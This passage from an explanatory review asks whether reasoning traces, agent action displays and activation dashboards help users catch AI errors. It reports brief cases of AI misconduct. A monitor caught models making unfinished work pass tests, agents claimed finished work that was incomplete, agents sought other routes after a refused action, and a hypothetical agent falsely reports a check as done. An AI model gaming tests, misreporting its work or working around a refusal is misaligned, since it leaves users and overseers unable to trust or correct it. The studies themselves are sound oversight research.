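A larger experiment found a clearer benefit from changing the layout. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 125 students checked worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Students saw plain text or one of three interactive versions: highlighted text, a program-like list or a diagram. They judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with plain text and 80.6% to 85.6% with the interactive versions. They took an average of 64.7 seconds with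 plain text and 57.9 to 60.1 seconds with the interactive versions, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained a planted error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group, so the improvement might partly reflect greater suspicion. Students found the faulty step 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the diagram, which is better evidence because they could not locate the step just by being suspicious. The paper also reports exactly the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the step and time, which is probably a copying error in at least two of the three.

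*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested whether people could spot mistakes that a model had made by itself. Eighty people each checked four solutions, two right and two wrong. One group saw the model's ordinary working, and the other saw self-contained steps, each with everything needed to check it. People found the self-contained steps easier to use and more useful, but judged only 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary working. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of a benefit. The self-contained steps also made the text about three times as long.

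*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) is the fullest comparison of formats. Fifty people recruited through university classes looked at reasoning that GPT-5 produced in six formats for arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Some examples contained one planted error.

| Format | Preferred it overall | Found the faulty step | Saw an error where there was none |
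|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step working | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Plain working did best on both measures. There were too few false alarms to rank the formats by them. Each person judged only one problem in each format, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably about three people. The differences in finding the faulty step are much larger, but the formats also varied in wording and length, so layout may not be the only cause.

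The results for structured views seem to conflict, which may be because the studies changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the same reasoning and made it easier to navigate, Schröppel's format added a great deal of text, and the formats that Lim and colleagues compared changed the reasoning itself. Users may benefit more from help in following short reasoning than from extra structure. The kind of error probably matters too, because a planted mistake sits in one step of otherwise sound reasoning, while a model's own mistake may begin with a misreading that affects everything after it.

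### Why fluent reasons persuade

People in Kim and colleagues' experiment could not tell a good explanation from a bad one. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, they rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% wanted to ask one if it gave no explanation, compared with 27.6% if it did. Kim and colleagues suggest that people without the time or knowledge to examine an explanation rely on superficial signs such as fluency, and language models are very fluent.

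People can judge answers less accurately when they feel they understand the reasoning. In the study of exam problems, participants who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. A confusing trace was apparently a useful warning, because most of the answers that came with one were wrong. A summariser that turned confused reasoning into a tidy paragraph would remove that warning.

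Participants were also poor judges of faithfulness. In 83.0% of cases, they said the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards.

Visible reasoning can influence people even when there is no answer to check. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed their habits and feelings with a chatbot that displayed supportive thoughts, expert-sounding thoughts or none. The display changed how much they trusted the chatbot and how empathetic it seemed.

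Users can check a reason if it contains something specific to compare with what they already know or can look up. The populations of Brazil and South America are specific enough to expose the error, as is the claim that 10% of £60 is £8, but a statement that "experts generally agree" is not. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), people doing such tasks said their reliance on an answer depended on whether they could inspect the values behind it, although self-reports are weak evidence of what people do.

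Whether users can check a reason also depends on what they know or can see. The traces for the exam problems contained plenty of equations, but many participants could not have identified the wrong ones. A driver who hears "Obstacle ahead" can check it just by looking at the road, and the employee asking about rent already knows whether they are self-employed.

### Experts and later review

Defenders of traces can object that these experiments mostly involve people who had little reason or ability to read one closely. A programmer whose assistant keeps changing the wrong file may learn from the trace that the assistant misunderstood the request, and can then reword it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing errors in traces, surveyed nine users chosen for their experience with reasoning models. Eight said they reviewed traces sometimes or often, which shows that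 some experts want traces but not how much the traces help them.

In the exam study, when participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 63.6% with a trace. The trace may not have caused the difference, because participants rated their own knowledge and these were a minority of the cases. People who can solve a problem themselves may not need a trace to see that an answer is wrong, but they may need one to find where the model went wrong. These experiments hardly measured whether traces help with this in realistic work.

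Traces have a stronger record in reviewing what a model has already done. In OpenAI's 2025 research, a monitor given only a model's actions caught 60% of attempts to make unfinished work pass its tests, while one also given the trace caught 95%, according to Naru News. This is a good reason for developers to keep traces and let auditors read them. It is a weaker reason to show them to everyone, because the monitor's task was to detect a known kind of cheating, whereas users have to decide whether to act on an answer.

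### Summaries against sources

Kim and colleagues compared explanations with sources but did not test reasoning traces, while the exam study compared traces, summaries and arguments without including sources. Neither study can show whether a current chatbot's reasoning summary helps users catch more errors than a few good links would.

An experiment could show people right and wrong answers from a current model, along with the product's own summary, the links, both or neither, chosen at random. It should use errors the model made by itself, and let people search the web, since users can normally do so. Researchers would record how often people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, and how long they took. They should recruit specialists as well as members of the public, because a trace that only slows a casual user might show a specialist which step to check.

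The same experiment could use hints to test whether faithful reasons help users. People would see answers that a hint had changed, some with a reason that mentioned the hint and others with a plausible reason that left it out. If people rejected more wrong answers when the reason mentioned the hint, without rejecting more right ones, faithfulness would have a measurable benefit for users.

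## Does showing an agent's actions help users supervise it?

The employee who gets a wrong answer about rent can still check it before filling in a tax return, but an agent with access to the tax authority's website might submit the return itself. Agents can delete files, send messages and spend money during a task, so an error can do harm before anyone reads the result. Errors also spread to later steps. If an agent enters the wrong arrival date for a flight, it will probably search for hotels on that date too, and the two steps will look consistent.

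Users start relying on an agent earlier than they would on an answer, because they rely on it whenever they let it continue, even if they are not looking at the screen. Calibrated reliance means stopping or correcting the wrong steps and letting the right ones go ahead.

### What agents show

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, analysed 22 agent systems and identified six design patterns. One shows the agent's reasoning, plans and actions step by step. Three others let users pause the agent or take over, set rules for when it needs approval, and edit its memory. Another makes users watch the agent on sensitive websites, and the last shows that it is working in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain its mistakes. Developers already have a commercial reason to display steps, since this makes a product easier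 to use, but few show whether the sandbox is still secure. Feng and colleagues want regulators to start with such neglected displays.

Existing products and prototypes show an agent's actions in six main ways:

- A status line gives the current activity and progress. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, has one.
- An editable plan lists the steps before the agent takes them. Devin, a coding agent, asks users to approve a plan instead of each step.
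- A live view shows the screen the agent is operating. OpenAI's browser agent Operator put it beside a written account of what the agent was doing.
- An action log records each command, click or file access, usually with its result.
- An approval request stops the agent until the user agrees. Operator asked before placing an order.
- A summary afterwards describes what the agent did.

Operator also had a "watch mode" that required users to supervise it directly on sites such as banking and email. Feng and colleagues compare this to Tesla's rule that drivers using its Full Self-Driving system keep their hands on the wheel. A person can obey either rule without paying attention.

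### A trip in forty steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon from 10 to 15 June. The agent has to buy return flights, find a guesthouse with free cancellation and pay its deposit by bank transfer. The whole task takes about 40 steps. At step 6, the agent enters 14 June as the return date. It never checks the guesthouse's cancellation terms. At step 29, it sends the deposit to an account it found on a fake copy of the guesthouse's website. It then reports that it has booked everything as requested.

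| Display | Wrong date | Wrong payee | Skipped check | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status line | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | An occasional glance |
| Editable plan | Visible only if the plan already has the wrong date | Not visible, because the agent has not yet found the account | Visible only if the plan omits the check | About a minute at the start |
| Live view | Visible for a few seconds | Visible for a few seconds, to someone who knows the right account | Very hard to notice, because nothing appears | The whole run |
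| Action log | Visible | Visible, but after the transfer | Visible as a missing entry | Several minutes to read 40 entries |
| Approval request before each payment | Visible if the request includes the dates | Visible if the request names the account holder | Not visible | A short interruption for each payment |
| Summary afterwards | Visible if it copies the date from the airline's confirmation | Too late | Hidden if the agent reports the check as done | Less than a minute |

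The log is the only place where a user could find all three errors, but by then the deposit has already been paid. An approval request is the best protection against paying the wrong person or company because the user can still refuse. The skipped check is the hardest error to find because the user has to notice that something is missing.

Pausing an agent at intervals so that the user can check its work can also save time. Suppose an agent books a trip in 40 steps of 10 seconds each and enters the wrong date at step 6. A user who notices the error at the end has to cancel bookings and let the agent repeat 35 steps, which takes almost six minutes. A user who notices it in a check after step 10 has the agent repeat only five steps, which takes 50 seconds. But if each check takes 20 seconds, checking after every step would add more than 13 minutes to a task that otherwise takes less than seven.

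*When Should Users Check?* (2025) used a model of this trade-off to decide where an agent should ask for confirmation. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with confirmations along the way than with a single one at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. These results are about speed and preference, but people may like a well-timed confirmation without noticing more errors.

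### Plans and live supervision

The best evidence on plans comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, such as setting alarms, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All said whether they trusted the plan and, later, the outcome.

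Three of the six original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every one would have judged half of them correctly. The four groups averaged 50% or 51%. People mostly trusted both the good plans and the flawed ones. Being able to edit a plan did not help them judge it, and it slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, partly because people changed correct plans. In the alarm task, for example, the agent succeeded less often when people could edit its plan.

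Checking each action clearly improved the outcome only for the trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. The share of correct outcomes rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, but more than three-quarters of the people who approved every step still ended up with the wrong trip. People also reported more effort when they were involved in planning and execution. Current agents would make fewer of these mistakes, though rarer mistakes may be harder to notice. Every group judged a plan, so the experiment measured the benefit of being able to change the plan more than the benefit of seeing it.

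Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, reviewed eleven agents, interviewed people who design and build such systems, and tested displays with users. In one study, 14 people designed and ran an agent that ordered from a coffee chain's website. One participant began by showing as much information as possible and found that it produced "way too much text". Another showed only the names of actions and could not tell whether the agent was following a sensible strategy when it opened one menu category after another looking for drinks with oat milk.

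Liang and colleagues report that the agent's reasoning helped more after a run than during it. Their example is one participant who could not tell during the run whether the agent was still thinking, had already chosen or was waiting for a page to load. This is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that a live display should make the agent's current state clear before explaining anything else.

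A prototype called Plover has a status bar that shows whether the agent is planning, working, paused, stuck or waiting for the user, and a plan below it that the user can edit during the run. When the agent needs to change course, the interface proposes the new steps instead of silently replacing the old ones. In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 38 difficult computer tasks, and it failed completely or partly on 26. When they repeated those 26 with a person stepping in about twice per task, the results improved on 23, including 17 that became complete successes.

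The paper's first author, who knew the system well, made the interventions. The experiment therefore shows roughly how much a skilled supervisor can improve the results, though some tasks might have gone better on a second attempt even without intervention. It does not show whether ordinary users would notice that something had gone wrong.

Users may struggle to notice what an agent is doing if they have to look in two places. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested how agents and their users cope with manipulative websites, and participants had to divide their attention between a live view and a written plan beside it. They also complained that Operator, which asked before placing an order, chose among several reasonable options without consulting them. An agent booking a trip to Lisbon might similarly ask permission to pay for a flight without mentioning a cheaper one an hour later.

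### How people answer approval requests

An approval request gives the user a chance to stop an action, but it works only if the user reads it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

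Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The high approval rate is not necessarily a sign of overreliance, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, while a command may mean little to them. But rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a revision, so the difference does not prove that people are better at finding errors in plans than in commands.

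In a more direct test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code users reject 3% of ordinary requests. If the testers did too, then late in a session they were only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one.

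The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for its own alternative, auto mode, in which a classifier program reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Auto mode stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic's announcement does not include how often it blocks safe ones, which is also needed to judge how well it distinguishes the two. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

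Developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, which was not measurably lower than among the rest. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

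Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because many requests also give people little to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common request in commercial products is a raw single-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traced 105 partly to the way users reviewed actions. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code that file contains.

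Approval requests may work better when they show an action's effect. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files, though they may just be more careful people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that a request should also show whether the user could recover from the action. For the deposit, "Pay €180 to R. Mendes, an account you have never paid. You cannot reverse this transfer." would give the user two reasons to stop, while "Allow payment?" would give none.

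Even a good request covers only actions that someone has classed as risky, and typing a return date would not normally be one of them. Developers in the survey more often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or changed more than they had asked (51%) than because it was about to run a dangerous command (34%). Refusing a request may not stop the agent either, because agents often look for another way to reach the same goal. A user who refuses the transfer to R. Mendes should therefore say why, or the agent may try to pay the same person by card.

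### Reviewing a finished run

Users reviewing a completed run are not under time pressure, and some displays make the review easier. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested *AgentGUI*, an interface that separates an agent's reasoning, tool use, timing and output files. Eight people answered questions about completed runs, using AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard for another. With AgentGUI they took an average of 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. The experiment measured how well people could find information when told what to look for, but the Lisbon traveller has no list of questions and may not think to ask about cancellation.

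Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to this one in *From Review to Reuse*. They asked 20 regular users of agents to judge whether an agent had completed office tasks, such as screening job applicants or sorting customer reviews. In every session, participants had the agent's output and a progress checklist modelled on Claude Cowork's. In half the sessions, they could also open a diagram of the agent's steps, with the inputs and outputs of each.

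Participants judged the result correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it. But every run contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have been right every time. The study therefore doesn't show whether the diagram helped people tell good runs from bad ones.

The diagram helped most when an error changed the diagram's shape. In one task, the agent's instructions left out a requirement to save non-fiction books to a third sheet. One participant saw branches leading to two sheets and realised that "There should be a third branch." All five people with the diagram caught this error, compared with four of six without it. When the agent read a list of existing reviews but did not use it to remove duplicates, only two of six people caught the error with the diagram, and none of five without it. The diagram did little for people judging an applicant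 from a fictional place that the agent had treated as European, because the mistake was in the content, not the sequence of steps.

Participants who compared sources, for example by setting the request beside the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. More careful people may have chosen to compare sources, but the output alone can mislead. One participant saw three applications in a folder and three rows in a spreadsheet, and wrongly assumed that the agent had done the job. A traveller who sees two flights and a guesthouse could make the same mistake.

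Reviewing afterwards also fits the way many developers already work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work. Wu, Wang and colleagues report that the developers did little live monitoring. They also used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The 12 everyday users of AI interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) could describe paying less attention but did not necessarily notice it as it happened.

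### Too much detail

Showing an agent's actions may give users too much to check. The Lisbon trip has 40 steps, and a coding agent may take hundreds. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people found basic records of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. This is worrying because a user who feels sure after a poor check may be worse off than one who knows they have not checked.

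Designers usually reply that a display can have layers. Plover shows short descriptions of the agent's actions by default and keeps the detailed logs and reasoning in a drawer. DiLLS, a tool by Sheng and colleagues, shows developers the overall plan first and lets them open individual actions when something looks wrong. Layers reduce the text on the screen while keeping the evidence available.

But the top layer has to give people a reason to look further. If the Lisbon trip ends with a row of green ticks, the traveller has no reason to open the log. Most participants in the experiment on explanations and sources by Kim and colleagues never opened a link, and a log doesn't help users who don't open it. A better top layer would show discrepancies, such as "You asked to return on 15 June. The ticket is for 14 June." Ordinary software could make this comparison if it stored the requested dates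 and read the airline's confirmation. It could also flag a first payment to an unknown account.

Finding a skipped step is harder, because software first has to work out what the request required. AgentGUI uses a second model for this, an automated manager that breaks a task into requirements, looks for evidence that each was met and sends the agent back to work if any are missing. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a task with 15 required files, running each of four small models 50 times. One check by the manager raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The scoring program checked only that the files existed, so the result is evidence that such a manager can find missing work, but not that it can find incorrect work. Users would still need to see which requirements the manager had looked for, in case it had overlooked one, such as free cancellation.

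### The log and the agent's own account

A language model generates the agent's final summary. The summary may be accurate, but the model could write "I confirmed free cancellation" without having opened the page. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

A log is better evidence of what an agent did than the model's own account, because the software that carries out an action can record it at the same moment. The entry "Transfer €180 to account ending 4471" exists because the software sent that instruction to the bank, and it does not depend on the model's memory or description of the run. Explanations of why the agent acted, however, come from the model, and a displayed reasoning trace may leave out what influenced a choice.

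Many displays mix recorded actions with text written by the model. In the prototyping tool that Liang and colleagues built, a designer could show an action's name (such as "click"), a description of its purpose, or the agent's reasoning. Software can record the click, but the model has to supply the purpose. Even the diagrams in the study of office tasks relied on a language model to work out how the recorded steps fitted together, so a missing branch could be a mistake in the diagram. An interface can reduce this confusion by marking which lines are recorded and which are written by the model, and by linking each claim in a summary to a log entry. If the agent never checked the cancellation terms, its claim "I confirmed free cancellation" would have no entry to link to.

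Logs also have limits. The entry "ran python3 setup.py" is true but does not show what the script did, and a record of clicks may be meaningless without screenshots. An agent that can edit the log could damage it, so the log has to be stored where the agent cannot write. Someone also has to read the log, and only 20% of the surveyed developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Records from outside the agent's software are often better still. The log shows that the agent chose a flight, while the airline's confirmation shows which flight the airline sold. For the Lisbon trip, the most useful final screen might include little of the agent's own writing and instead put the original request beside the airline's dates, the name on the account that received the deposit and the guesthouse's cancellation terms, with a blank for anything the agent never retrieved.

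## Displays that read the model's internal activity

When an agent explains why it acted, or a chatbot gives reasons for its answer, the model generates that explanation. Some researchers therefore want displays computed from activations, the numbers a network produces internally as it runs. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, argue that asking a model to explain itself doesn't work, because its explanations are often convincing but spurious.

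The text of a reply may also leave out what matters. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, give the example of a model that puts agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy but doesn't show this in its reply. A program that checked the reply for flattery might find none, even though the activations could still differ from those of a model that puts accuracy first. Software can also read activations before the model starts writing, with little extra computation.

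*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, suggests that this kind of dashboard might help users spot errors. Few people outside research have been able to try one. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven interfaces that expose a model's internals, but only three are meant for ordinary users. These are the dashboard by Chen and colleagues and two interfaces from Karny's group at the MIT Media Lab.

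### From a pair of prompts to a dial

The MIT group's first study was Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*. Both studies used the same basic method. In the 2026 version, which ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, the steps for empathy were these:

1. Claude wrote five pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair told the model to respond with understanding and compassion, and the other told it to respond with detachment.
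2. The model answered 40 questions under every instruction, such as how to support a friend who had just lost their job. This produced 400 replies.
3. A second model scored each reply for empathy, and the researchers discarded replies that did not fit their instruction.
4. Software averaged the activations for the empathetic replies and for the unempathetic ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a list of numbers that serves as the direction for empathy.
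5. When a user sent a message, software took the activation at the end of it, just before the reply began, and calculated how far it lay along that direction.
6. The interface rescaled this score and displayed it.

The score is

s = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

where v is the direction and a is the new activation. To get a · v, multiply each number in a by the matching number in v and add the results. ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v.

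An activation in this model has 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers, but this example uses only two numbers. If the empathetic replies average (3, 1) and the unempathetic ones average (−1, −1), the direction v is the difference, (4, 2), and ‖v‖² is 16 + 4 = 20. A new activation of (2, 1) has a score of (2 × 4 + 1 × 2) ÷ 20 = 0.5. If the highest score in trial conversations was 1.25, the dial shows 0.5 ÷ 1.25, or 40% empathetic. The interface divides negative scores by the lowest trial score and shows them as "unempathetic".

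An activation of (1, 3) would also score 0.5, because the calculation ignores differences at right angles to the direction. The point halfway between the two groups' averages, (1, 0), scores 0.2 rather than zero, so the dial would show a model at the midpoint as slightly empathetic. With other averages, it could show a model at the midpoint as unempathetic. A change in the score is therefore easier to interpret than whether the score is positive or negative.

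The interface shows the scores as a ring of wedges, with longer wedges for stronger traits. Users may still be unsure what a score of 40% means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some people took a chatbot's percentage confidence as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

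### The chatbot's guesses about the user

Chen and colleagues, a Harvard group that includes Viégas and Wattenberg, built an early version of the instruments those two had proposed. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, shows a chatbot's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage for each. Users can correct a guess and have the chatbot answer again.

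The researchers trained linear probes rather than subtracting averages. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how to weight the numbers in an activation. The examples were thousands of invented conversations in which a model played a user with a given trait, such as age. To read the model's estimate of a trait, the software added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and took the activation at its end. On conversations held back from training, the probes' accuracy ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age.

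A probe could detect a guess about the user that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues tested this by pushing the activations towards, for example, an older or a younger user, and checking whether GPT-4 could match each answer to the intended user. They asked 30 questions for each attribute. When they changed the activations using the probes that were best at reading, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly 80% to 93% of the time. A second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's own message, was slightly worse at reading but raised this to between 93% and 100%. In one example, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's status to low, its answer stated that there were no direct flights.

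Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, then used the system to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy on invented conversations. Across all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The invented conversations may be part of the reason, since the researchers had told the model to make each one reflect the user's gender. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes a Harvard workshop where participants worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight.

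A display can accurately show what a chatbot assumes about a user even when the assumption is wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. He could then see why the advice was bad and what to correct. A note such as "This answer assumes that you are self-employed" would do the same for the employee asking about rent. Nobody has tested a probe for employment status, but the same method might work.

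Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's model of them (6.11 out of 7), although five described it as uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it," one said. Nearly half found biased answers by changing the settings. One participant who had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got an eight-day one after setting status to low. Three found the answers fuller after setting their gender to male.

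Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had guessed who they were. This is a poor reason to rely on it, because a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still be wrong about flights. The controls offer a better basis for judging answers, because if changing the user's presumed income changes a factual answer, at least one version must be wrong. The study didn't measure whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, so its evidence is about noticing bias.

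### Predicting a chatbot's personality

In the 2025 study, 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. They predicted how strongly it would show 16 traits, including empathy, honesty and sycophancy, and then talked to it for up to ten minutes. The traits formed eight pairs of opposites. One group saw the ring of wedges before chatting, and the other saw only definitions of the traits.

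People misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. Their predictions still rose and fell with the scores for every trait, so they had some idea of what their instructions would do. Part of the mismatch may come from the scales, because participants rated traits out of 10, while each score was a share of the highest one that test prompts produced. An 8 out of 10 for empathy therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed score. Karny and colleagues also caution that converting coarse ratings may have made the predictions look more extreme.

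Participants made these predictions before anyone saw the display, so their errors suggest that users need one but don't show that it helps. The group with the display revised their instructions about as often as the others (1.64 versions against 1.58), ended up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They did rate the display's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, and they reported more trust in their chatbot afterwards than the others did (5.60 against 5.13, d = 0.46). The evidence for this difference in trust is weak, because the change in trust over the study did not differ measurably between the groups.

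More trust without better choices is worrying, but the task gave people little reason to change anything because most sensible instructions for a supportive chatbot produce an acceptable one. One participant who had asked for honesty did notice a useful discrepancy. The display indicated that honesty wasn't a priority, and then "the bot presented false information."

In the first session of the 2026 study, all 246 participants saw definitions but no display. They read a chatbot's instructions, predicted six traits, chatted for ten minutes and then rated the traits. Their ratings were further from the scores than their predictions. In a second session, 81 people again saw only definitions, 85 saw a fixed ring based on the instructions, and 80 saw a ring that updated after every message. The updating version also charted each trait over time and flagged the largest change.

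The researchers measured each person's error as the root-mean-square difference between their trait ratings and the scores. People with either display made smaller errors than those without one. The difference was d = 0.49 for predictions and 0.34 to 0.36 for ratings after the chat, depending on whether these were compared with the score at the start, at the end or averaged over the conversation. At d = 0.36, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than one without it about 60% of the time. People with the updating display made smaller errors than those with the fixed one (d = 0.32), but only when ratings were compared with the average score.

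The display also seemed to limit overconfidence. On a seven-point scale, people without the display rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher at the end of the study than at the start, while those with it showed no such rise. The rise was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so this finding needs replication.

### How the researchers set the "true" level

The meaning of these gains depends on how the studies defined a correct rating. Both used the score computed from the activations, which is the same score the display showed.

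Karny and colleagues checked the scores. For the 2026 study, Claude wrote ten instructions asking for each trait at each level from 1 to 10. The scores rose almost linearly with the requested level, which accounted for at least 90% of their variation for all six traits. Three people, one of them from the research team, then graded 60 of the instructions without knowing the requested level, and their grades differed from it by about one point on average. In the same kind of check in the 2025 study, the requested level accounted for up to 90% of the variation for some traits but only 34% for hallucination.

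These checks show that the scores follow what the instructions ask for, but not that a score matches how a reply reads to a person, since the human graders saw the instructions and not the conversations. In the prediction task, people in the second session had the display beside the form and could copy it. The researchers answer that the later rating covered the whole conversation, so no single reading revealed the answer. But someone could still do well by remembering roughly where the wedges had been and ignoring what the chatbot wrote.

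One participant asked a chatbot for advice on making friends and breaking into audiobook narration, and found it "very kind and empathetic". The chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the study counted the participant's judgment as badly wrong. But the replies read as supportive. The model's internal state may have been less empathetic than its words suggested, or the dial may have been wrong, perhaps because its zero point was misplaced.

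In two other cases, the empathy score may partly reflect the topic. It fell to −0.65 when one person turned to retirement accounts, and averaged −0.46 while another asked about politics and savings. Answers about retirement accounts may not call for empathy. But the person who asked about them found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", which fits the low score.

Readers who had not seen the display could rate the transcripts, and their ratings would show whether the display teaches people about the chatbot's visible behaviour. For states that are not apparent from the text, the model's subsequent behaviour would be a better standard. If a high sycophancy reading is informative, the model should then be more likely to agree with a false statement from the user.

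### A gauge or a cause

A direction can correlate with a trait without helping to produce it. If the empathetic examples were also longer, the direction might partly reflect length, and the dial would move whenever the model was about to write a long reply.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for detecting a concept with directions for changing the model's output. The study started from the difference between the averages of two groups of examples, then adjusted it by degrees for the variation within each group. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best direction for detecting the concept differed from the best one for changing the output in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Detection worked better with more adjustment, while changing the output worked better close to the unadjusted difference.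 Karny's group used the unadjusted difference to detect traits, so adjusting it might make their dials more accurate.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's internal activity that separated true from false statements across many subjects. Shifting the activity along this direction made the model's answers slightly worse, although directions specific to one subject did improve them. A model may therefore contain information about truth that has little influence on what it writes.

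A warning can be useful even if the activity it reads doesn't cause the behavior it predicts, just as people can use a barometer to decide whether to take an umbrella even though it doesn't cause rain. A control works only if the activity it changes affects the model's behavior, and the experiments by Chen and colleagues give good evidence of this for their second set of probes. A display meant to explain a decision must also read activity that helped cause it. Huang and colleagues point out that a hiring model may detect an applicant's gender without using it in its recommendation. Showing "gender: female" beside a rejection would suggest discrimination, which the reading alone can't establish. To test for it, an auditor could change the part of the activation that represents gender and see whether the recommendation changes.

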